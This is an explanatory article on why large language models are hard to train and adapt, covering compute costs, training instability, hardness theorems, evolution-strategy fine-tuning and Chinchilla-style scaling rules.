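# Why very large learning systems get harder to train and adapt, and the methods that keep them trainable

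## What gets harder when a learning system grows?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a few have trillions. Developers keep making them bigger because bigger networks trained on more text have generally performed better.

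Besides needing more computation, large networks are difficult to configure, their training sometimes fails weeks into a run, they do not fit on one chip, and changing them after training takes a lot of hardware. Engineers have found ways to reduce each of these problems, some based on theory and others closer to rules of thumb.

### Training, step by step

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's parameters start out random, so its first guesses are random too. The training program takes a batch of text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures the error. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69,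 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

To lower the loss, the program has to know which way to push each parameter. The gradient is the list of answers: for every parameter, how the loss changes if that parameter moves a little. Testing the parameters one at a time would take one run of the network for each, which is hopeless with billions of them. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass, working from the output towards the input and applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. An optimiser then turns the gradient into an update. In its plainest form the rule is

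new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

and the cycle starts again with fresh text. AdamW, the long-standing default optimiser, also keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients, and it shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

A learning rate that is too small wastes computation, and one that is too large makes the updates overshoot and the loss climb. People choose the learning rate before training, rather than having the system learn it, as they do the batch size and the number of layers. These choices are called hyperparameters, or settings.

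The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published unusually full records of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model's first and longest training stage, for example, ran for 450,000 steps with about 34 million tokens in each batch, or 15.1 trillion tokens in all.

Like nearly every current language model, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one basic design. Each token passes through the stack as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the network's width (6,144 here), and the number of layers is its depth (61). In each layer, attention first compares each token with the tokens before it, weights those earlier tokens by their apparent relevance, and mixes in information from them in proportion. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple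 non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Residual connections add the input of each part to its output, so that a signal can pass through many layers unchanged, and normalisation steps rescale the numbers to keep them in a sensible range.

Most layers of this model also use a mixture of experts. Instead of one large feed-forward network, these layers have 192 smaller ones, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert. The model has roughly 375 billion parameters in total but uses only about 23.6 billion for a given token, whereas a dense model uses all of its parameters every time. The memory required therefore depends on the total parameter count, while the arithmetic per token depends on the active count.

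In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast corpus, and this stage uses most of the computation. Fine-tuning continues training on narrower data, often demonstrations of how to carry out a task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a checking program or another model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model receives only a score for each attempt, not the correct token for each position.

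Developers combine these stages in different orders. The K2 Team applied reinforcement learning to separate copies of its largest model in five domains, merged the copies into one set of weights, and finished with fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes fine-tuning a specialist model for each domain, improving it by reinforcement learning, and then training a single model to imitate all the specialists.

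### Linear, quadratic, exponential

Planning depends on the rule by which a resource requirement grows, but people say a requirement "explodes" when they mean only that it is large. Let n be the size of something, such as the length of a text or the number of settings.

| Size n | Linear cost (n) | Quadratic cost (n²) | Exponential cost (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
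| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 80 | 80 | 6,400 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Going from 40 to 80 doubles the work under linear growth, quadruples it under quadratic growth, and multiplies it by about a trillion under exponential growth. If each unit in the table were one arithmetic operation, the bottom right-hand cell would equal more than half of the arithmetic in the pre-training run just described.

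Strictly, blow-up means the exponential growth in the last column, where each fixed increase in size multiplies the resources needed by a fixed factor greater than one. Linear and quadratic growth can also cause serious problems, but more money and chips can keep up with them over a wide range of sizes, whereas exponential growth soon exceeds any budget.

In its plain form, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows quadratically. A text twice as long needs about four times as many. DeepSeek's engineers compress the stored record of earlier tokens, and with a million tokens of text their larger model needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token that its predecessor needed. *AI scaling*, a research page from the non-profit institute Epoch AI, lists a September 2026 measurement of how long four models take to begin a reply. The delay grew quadratically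 with text length for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and almost linearly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The growth rate therefore depends on the method, and a better method can sometimes lower it.

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown exponentially over time because developers chose to spend more each year. We therefore can't infer from this growth how the computation needed to train a model depends on its size.

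### Five costs

The standard estimate of training computation, used in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, is a constant times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a mixture of experts, only active parameters count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Computation grows linearly if only one of the two quantities increases. Developers usually increase both, and a model with twice the active parameters and twice the training text takes four times the computation, so the growth is quadratic, not exponential.

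Testing every combination of ten values for each of k design and training settings takes 10^k training runs, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of settings. Each run also takes more computation as the model grows. Nobody searches this way at full size. To choose a batch size for its largest model, the K2 Team trained 54 small models, covering three widths between 512 and 768, two batch sizes for each width, and nine learning rates for each batch size. The smaller batch lowered the training loss at all three widths. On text held back from training, it lowered the loss by 1.1% at one width and 0.4% at another, but raised it by 0.1% at the third. On that basis, the team halved the planned batch size for a model eight times as wide as its widest test model. The evidence is thin, but better evidence would have taken far more computation.

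Instability has no comparably simple formula. Training runs don't always recover from a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the loss. After a bad spike, engineers often roll the run back to a saved copy, or checkpoint. The K2 Team rolled back four of its smaller models at most 1.2 times per 100,000 steps. It rolled back its largest model 13.8 times per 100,000 steps in the first half of pre-training and 4.6 times in the second. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed more rollbacks than the 32-billion-parameter model.

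A signal can grow exponentially with the number of layers it passes through. If every layer enlarged it by a tenth, 61 layers would enlarge it about 330-fold and 108 layers nearly 30,000-fold. *DeepSeek-V4* reports this kind of problem with hyper-connections, a wider variant of the residual connection, which frequently became numerically unstable when many layers were stacked. The fix was to constrain the residual mapping so that it cannot enlarge the signal.

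Larger models require coordinating more hardware, first because they don't fit in one chip's memory. The finished weights of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* take up 758 gigabytes, and each chip in the cluster that trained it holds 141, so the weights alone would fill five chips and part of a sixth. Training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser records. Doing more computation by a given date takes more chips too, and more chips mean more messages between them and more breakdowns. If chips fail independently, the expected number of failures per day is proportional to the number of chips. The K2 Team treated automatic restarts as routine and saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Messages between chips also take time, and *Hugging Carbon* cites a measurement for mixture-of-experts models in which communication took 32% of total training time.

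Large models are also harder to adapt after training. Updating all the weights of a finished model requires a gradient and optimiser records for every one of them, however small the new data set, so the memory needed grows linearly with total parameters. Each adapted version is also another full copy to store. Adaptation can take little computation compared with pre-training. The final fine-tuning of the K2 Team's largest model used 330 billion tokens, around 2% of the pre-training total. But the work multiplies with the number of versions, and the chip company NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models while developing the final system described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Methods that train only a small fraction of the weights reduce the memory and storage needed.

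### The present scale

Among openly documented models of 2026, NVIDIA's has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for NVIDIA's model and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁴ for the K2 Team's largest model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI went from one trillion parameters with 32 billion active in *Kimi K2* (2025) to 2.8 trillion with 104 billion active in *Kimi K3* (2026).

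Companies with closed models publish less. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, though larger runs may well exist. Grok 4's figure is about fifty times DeepSeek's. Epoch AI puts the cost of the run at about $500 million, compared with $2 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Costs have grown more slowly mostly because a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023. When Epoch AI analyzed only the final training run, using a series that begins in 2016, it found that hardware and energy costs rose 2.4-fold a year. Development costs also include research staff, who accounted for 29 to 49% of the total for key models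 such as GPT-4.

### From one scale to the next

At this pace of growth, developers are nearly always training models larger than those on which they last checked their methods. NVIDIA's engineers trained a 550-billion-parameter model using the recipe and settings of the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), with a few adjustments. The larger model's loss diverged twice. The engineers traced the first failure, at around 8 trillion tokens, to the lower numerical precision they had used to add up gradients for the output layer in order to speed up the run. Restoring the precision fixed it. They never found the cause of the second failure, near 16 trillion tokens. They went back to a checkpoint at 15 trillion, began lowering the learning rate early, and cut the run short at 20 trillion tokens, compared with 25 trillion for the smaller model.

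Larger models are not always less stable to train. The Kimi Team reports no loss spikes over the 15.5 trillion training tokens of *Kimi K2*, which has more total parameters than NVIDIA's model, but the team had modified the optimiser to prevent instability. NVIDIA's engineers could not find out beforehand whether their own run would be stable without a full test of the recipe at the new size, which takes as much compute as the run itself. The same problem applies to every method for limiting the five difficulties, because researchers find a method at one scale and then have to trust it at the next. The evidence has to show how well that trust has been justified so far, and whether it should extend to systems at or above human level.

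## If training is intractable in the worst case, why does it work at all?

Since the 1980s, theorists have proved in several ways that finding the best weights for a neural network is intractable in the worst case. Developers nevertheless train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, and mostly succeed. They can do this because they solve an easier problem than the one in the theorems, and because backpropagation efficiently computes which way to move every weight.

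### What the theorems prove

In these theorems, a "training" algorithm receives a network design, a list of data points with their correct outputs, and a target error. It must decide whether any weights bring the total error on those points down to the target, regardless of how the network would perform on new data. The algorithm counts as a solution only if it answers correctly for every possible data set, including those designed to defeat it.

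NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. The known exact algorithms take exponential time on the worst inputs.

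Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved the classic result in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons that receive those inputs, and one output neuron that receives the hidden neurons' outputs. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They showed that deciding whether any weights classify every training example correctly is NP-complete. This holds even though the network always has three neurons and only the number of inputs and examples grows.

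Training a neural network can be NP-hard even when each data point is just a pair of numbers. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2024) proves this for networks with one output and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof lets the number of neurons grow, and it holds even when the target error is zero. The best exact algorithm the paper cites takes time roughly proportional to 2ᵏ × nᵈᵏ for k neurons, n data points and d inputs. With ten neurons, a thousand points and two inputs, that is about 10⁶³ steps.

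Other theorists have placed training in a class called the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), which includes all of NP and which most theorists think is larger. It contains the problems that can be expressed as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is complete for this class (as hard as anything in it) for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs. However, they chose which neurons to connect to make the network especially hard to train.

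Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) closed that loophole in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*. Their result holds for ordinary networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. With a single output, the problem is in NP. They also proved that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, which floating-point numbers can't represent exactly.

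### Why practice escapes

Froese and Hertrich's proof shows what a worst-case data set can look like. They start with a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that exactly one of the three variables in every clause is true. They then translate the puzzle into points on a plane. A function built from four neurons can fit one group of these points only by forming a straight ridge, which can run in only a few directions. Each direction stands for a choice in the puzzle. The groups interlock so that the ridges can fit all the points only if the puzzle has a solution.

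Ordinary text differs from the worst case because a model can lower its loss in stages, first by learning which words are common, then which words tend to follow each other, and so on. No one has proved that natural data are easy in this sense. The main evidence is that training keeps working on them.

Developers also don't need the best weights. NVIDIA's engineers released their largest model even though they had cut its training short. But accepting a good solution isn't enough by itself to make training tractable. Froese and Hertrich's hard cases have a target error of zero, and ten times zero is still zero, so their theorem also rules out any fast method that always comes within, say, ten times the minimum error. They also cite hardness results for some kinds of additive error. Bertschinger and colleagues say it is an open question whether approximate training belongs to NP. Tolerating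 error therefore helps mainly when nobody designed the data to be difficult.

The hard cases also share a shortage of neurons. As Froese and Hertrich note, a network with at least as many hidden neurons as data points can always fit the data exactly, provided identical inputs never carry different labels. The weights are even easy to find:

1. Project all n points onto a random line, which gives n different numbers, and sort them.
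2. Give each point its own neuron, with a threshold just below that point and above the previous one. The first point now activates only the first neuron, the second point only the first two, and so on.
3. Choose the first neuron's output weight to fit the first point. Choose the second neuron's to correct whatever error remains at the second point, and continue. A later neuron can't spoil an earlier fit, because it outputs zero there.

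After the sorting, this takes about n² operations. A problem that is NP-hard with few neurons can therefore be solved in quadratic time with enough of them. The worst-case results give no reason to expect size itself to make training harder, and if anything they suggest that the difficulty comes from making a network too small.

But this construction only memorises the data, and nobody trains a network that way. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019), Simon Du, Xiyu Zhai and colleagues proved a theorem about gradient descent itself. They assume one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random starting weights, fixed output weights, squared error, a small learning rate, and inputs of length one, no two of them parallel. The number of neurons must be at least proportional to n⁶, where n is the number of training examples, with further factors that depend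 on how similar the examples are and on the accepted probability of failure. Then, with high probability, every step shrinks the training error by at least a fixed proportion, so the error tends to zero. The proof works because, with so many neurons, each neuron's weights barely have to change. The network's output therefore stays close to a linear function of its weights, which is easy to fit.

Real networks are far from meeting these conditions. The theorem would require something like 10¹⁸ neurons for a thousand data points, before the other factors. Large language models don't have more parameters than data. For example, the K2 Team trained its largest model on about forty tokens per parameter. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no weights can bring the loss to zero. Pre-training also changes what the layers compute far more than the proof permits.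 Fine-tuning comes closer in one respect, because it often adjusts hundreds of millions of weights or more using only a few thousand examples. For pre-training, the theorem is at best a hint about why extra parameters help.

### What a gradient costs

Even when good weights can be found, training is practical only if computing the gradient takes little computation. Consider one layer, which multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The backward pass through the layer starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. It multiplies these derivatives by the transpose of the weight matrix to get the derivatives for the layer below, which takes another two FLOP per weight. It also multiplies each output's derivative by each input to get the derivative for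 the weight between them, and adds the result to the batch total, which takes two more FLOP per weight.

The usual estimate for training is six FLOP per weight per token. This is three times the compute needed to run the network forward, and the multiple doesn't depend on the number of weights. Backpropagation saves compute by reusing each layer's derivatives for all the layers below it. It needs extra memory, because the program must keep intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them.

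The alternative, finite differences, tests the weights one at a time, which takes one forward run per weight plus one for comparison. For a dense model with a billion parameters, a forward run on one token takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in 6 × 10⁹ FLOP, while finite differences need 2 × 10¹⁸, over 300 million times as much.

Suppose a model has a billion parameters, a batch contains a million tokens, and a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Computing the gradient then takes six seconds with backpropagation and 63 years with finite differences. A single update by finite differences would use about as much arithmetic as the K2 Team's entire pre-training run for its largest model. The arithmetic needed for a gradient grows linearly with the number of parameters under backpropagation and quadratically under finite differences. Neither is exponential,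 but at this size the difference is enough to make finite differences impractical while backpropagation remains routine.

### Searching without a gradient

Instead of measuring every derivative, one could try random changes to all the weights at once and keep those that reduce the loss. In high dimensions, a small random step usually changes the loss far less than an equally long step along the gradient. To see how much less, suppose the gradient points along the first axis in d dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and a random arrow of length one is then the arrow's first coordinate. The squares of the arrow's d coordinates add up to one, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. For a billion parameters that is about 1 in 32,000, so a small step along the random arrow typically changes the loss by about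 1/32,000 as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

Picking the best of many random directions hardly helps. In a model with d parameters, the chance that a random direction falls within 60 degrees of the gradient is roughly 0.87ᵈ, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d. For a billion parameters, that number has more than 60 million digits. A lemma in *Hyper-ES* (2026) similarly shows that picking the best direction hardly helps when the logarithm of the population size is small compared with d.

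Averaging does much better. If we score N random changes and add them up in proportion to their scores, the useful parts accumulate while the rest largely cancels, and the cosine with the gradient rises to about √(N/d). A good estimate of the gradient still needs N comparable to d, so the number of changes has to grow linearly with the size of the model.

Evolution strategies are methods of this averaging kind, and engineers long assumed that they could not handle large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using populations of just 30. They put earlier populations at 10,000 or more, for networks with at most a few million parameters. (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a maximum of 1,440 for the best-known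 of those earlier studies, which is still far more than 30.)

At each step, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to every weight in each copy. The copies answer the training questions and receive scores. The program converts these to z-scores, by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, and then applies

new weights = old weights + α × average of (z-score × noise)

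where α is the learning rate. It stores only the random seeds, from which it can regenerate the noise, and it never runs the network backward, so it needs little more memory than ordinary use of the model.

Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of reinforcement learning. All methods used the same total number of training-question evaluations. They tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution strategies settings throughout.

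| Model (parameters) | Before, % correct | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (1 billion) | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
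| LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

These gains are large, but they come from one narrow task. Sarkar and colleagues used a different version of the method with much larger populations and also beat GRPO on Countdown. Their 1.5-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware and in the same time. When they fine-tuned Qwen transformers, however, their results were similar to GRPO's. It seems fairly safe to conclude that evolution strategies can fine-tune models of this size, but it is much less certain that they generally do it better than reinforcement learning.

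### Why thirty copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues suggested that an older finding might explain why training works. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning within a small number of dimensions can work as well as adjusting every weight. This is also why adapters with very few parameters are useful.

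Having only a few useful directions doesn't by itself make a random step effective, because almost all of the step's length still lies in useless directions. But movement in those directions can do less harm. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) attributes the small populations to the low-dimensional curvature of the reward. If the reward curves downward in only a few directions, the model can move a long way in all the others without getting worse.

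Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out the trade-off for a simplified reward surface. The expected improvement from one step is approximately

gain along the gradient − (α² / 2N) × total curvature

where total curvature means the curvature added up over all directions. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the penalty. If most directions are flat, the total stays modest even with billions of them, and a small N makes the penalty negligible. Beyond that point, extra copies make the update more accurate but no more useful.

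To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and measured the improvement per step for different population sizes. The improvement rose with population size up to about 30, then levelled off. At that size, they estimate that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the right one. This is as inaccurate as the geometry predicts, but it mostly doesn't harm the model's performance. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, a summary from the company laboratory behind much of this work, adds that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension. If that holds up, a bigger model wouldn't need a bigger population.

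In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) propose instead that helpful small changes to a large pre-trained model are common. They applied 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the share that improved accuracy on reasoning tasks rose steadily with model size. They then replaced step-by-step training with a random search, in which they tried thousands of random changes, kept the 50 best resulting models, and chose each answer by a vote among them. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation, though each answer takes 50 model runs instead of one. They found that part of the gain, for their method and some of the others, came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

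A later replication, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), found less consistent results. It tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models on school mathematics problems, selected the 20 best, and tested those on new problems. Some still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the selected changes did.

Dailey and colleagues also found that the model kept improving even when none of its 30 randomly changed copies outperformed it, which an abundance of good changes can't explain. Many copies did better than the model early in training, but partway through, none did. In billions of dimensions, all the random changes have almost the same length, so the copies lose roughly the same amount to curvature. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, and what remains shows which directions were less bad than others. When the researchers used less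 noise, more of the copies beat the original, but training went more slowly because random irregularities in the scores obscured the differences between copies. Following only the best of the 30, with the step scaled down to the usual length, also worked less well than the weighted average. Good changes may well be plentiful at the start of fine-tuning, but later improvement seems to come mostly from averaging.

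Populations smaller than 30 can also work. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using a population of two. They scored answers as right or wrong and did not divide the scores by their standard deviation. With two copies, that division gives any difference in score, however small, the same effect on the update, and training stalled or performance fell when it was used. They don't claim that two copies are always enough.

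This wandering may be harmful. Dailey and colleagues cite a finding from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) that the total displacement of the weights matches the formula for a random walk to within a few percent. With their settings, the formula gives about 0.002 per weight over a 500-step run. *Hyper-ES* treats such drift as a source of instability and addresses it by searching only a small space built from directions that gradient descent has already found useful.

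### Training from scratch

Each of these language models was pre-trained before the random search began, and pre-training seems to be what makes the search feasible. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They applied 1,000 random changes to each of three versions of the network, looking for a change that would make it continue a particular straight line well. Small changes to the untrained version had almost no effect on its predictions, and good solutions were far away. When the network had been trained on many types of curve, some of the changes made it fit the line well. The version trained only on straight lines already predicted the line almost perfectly, so random changes did not help.

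The penalty formula supports the same conclusion. In fine-tuning, a few directions matter and the rest are nearly flat. Pre-training has to build all of the model's abilities, and the total curvature may not stay small in the process. Small populations can work from random starting weights when the network is tiny. Dailey and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way with a population of 16, but it had only 60,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model.

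Sarkar and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, using a method called EGGROLL. Ordinary evolution strategies need a full-sized noise matrix for every weight matrix in every copy of the model. EGGROLL builds each noise matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, which in the simplest case are a single column and a single row. A chip can then evaluate many copies in one batch, at up to 91% of the speed of just running the model, so very large populations become practical.

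They trained a recurrent language model with 6 layers and a width of 256 from scratch to predict text one character at a time. All its weights were 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward because it relies on very small adjustments. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. It did far worse with a population of two.

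So evolution strategies can pre-train a language model, but this result doesn't show that they do it as well as backpropagation. The largest run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. The transformer used plain gradient descent rather than a modern optimiser such as AdamW, and it had a different architecture, so the gap of 0.18 bits can't be attributed to the training method alone. Both models were also very weak by current standards, since large language models get below one bit per byte.

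The same researchers proved that the update, averaged over infinitely many copies, approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters d grows, provided the noise per weight shrinks faster than 1/√d. The proof doesn't give the number of copies a real run would need, and nobody has yet measured how that number grows when a language model starts from random weights.

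## How much computation does training take as a model grows?

Backpropagation keeps the arithmetic for each token proportional to the number of weights. The total for a training run also depends on the number of tokens. Since 2020, developers have twice changed their minds about how many tokens a model of a given size should get.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Multiplying the six operations per weight per token by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives the usual estimate for a whole run, which comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

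training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

The number of parameters, N, depends on the network's depth and width. In the standard design, a layer of width d has 4d² parameters in attention and 8d² in its feed-forward network, so a model with L layers has about 12Ld² in total. Doubling the depth therefore doubles N, and doubling the width quadruples it.

The estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which involve no weights. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that these add a fraction T/(12d) to the estimate, where T is the text length in tokens and d is the model's width. When both are 8,192, that is about 8%. If the text were 64 times longer and the width stayed the same, the comparisons would take about five times as much arithmetic as everything else. The K2 Team used texts of about 8,000 tokens throughout pre-training and moved to 512,000 only for the last 0.3 trillion tokens before post-training.

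For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in about a week if they were never idle. In practice they are sometimes idle, so training takes longer.

### The twenty-token rule

Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. They strongly favored the bigger model. With ten times the computation, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on around 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

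Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different answer after training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine computation budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest final loss, because smaller models couldn't make full use of the text and larger ones used up the budget before training on enough of it. The best size grew as the 0.49 power of computation and the best number of tokens as the 0.51 power, so the two should grow at almost the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter.

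They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A run stopped partway through its schedule has a higher loss than a run scheduled to end at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Running Chinchilla also took a quarter as much computation as running Gopher.

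With 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and the training cost becomes 120N². It grows with the square of the model's size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |

The 700-billion-parameter run would take the thousand chips nearly two years. It would still use less computation than the training of xAI's Grok-3, which in February 2025 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP.

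Later checks support the twenty-token rule. One of the three original methods, a formula fitted to all the results, implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor. One of the original researchers later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

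The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not fixed, though. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best model size grows in proportion to the training text measured in bytes rather than in tokens, so a tokenizer that packs more text into each token changes the ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a finding that better data lower it. The finding that model and data should grow equally is more robust than the ratio itself.

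### Why developers now go far past twenty

The rule minimises the computation for training and ignores what happens afterwards. Running a finished model takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves computation every time someone uses it. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula shows what the saving costs:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

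The first term is the loss that remains at any scale, because even a perfect model can't always guess the next word. The second is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training.

For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.974. A model half as large can reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training the smaller model takes 30% more computation, but each token it later processes takes half as much. Its total computation is therefore lower after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, which is not many for a popular product.

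Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than they did a few years ago. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Epoch AI found that the ratio of tokens to active parameters in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models were at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Very large dense models stayed closer to the Chinchilla ratio. In Epoch AI's data, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 was trained on 26 tokens per parameter in 2024.

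The square law therefore describes one training policy, which developers don't have to follow. The K2 Team trained four models on the same 21.9 trillion tokens, so training computation grew only linearly with active parameters. The smallest model, with 3.7 billion parameters, took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly as much as Chinchilla.

Text may also run short. Hoffmann and colleagues' projection for a model with 10 trillion parameters calls for 216 trillion tokens, more than six times what DeepSeek used for its largest model. Developers can repeat text or generate more, and about 10 trillion of the tokens in *K2-Horizon* were synthetic. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the loss formula to such cases by replacing D with

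fresh tokens + η × derived tokens

where η is between 0 and 1 and depends on the model's size and on how much derived text there already is. Derived tokens cost as much to train on as fresh ones, so if η is one half, a developer pays for two tokens and gets the benefit of one.

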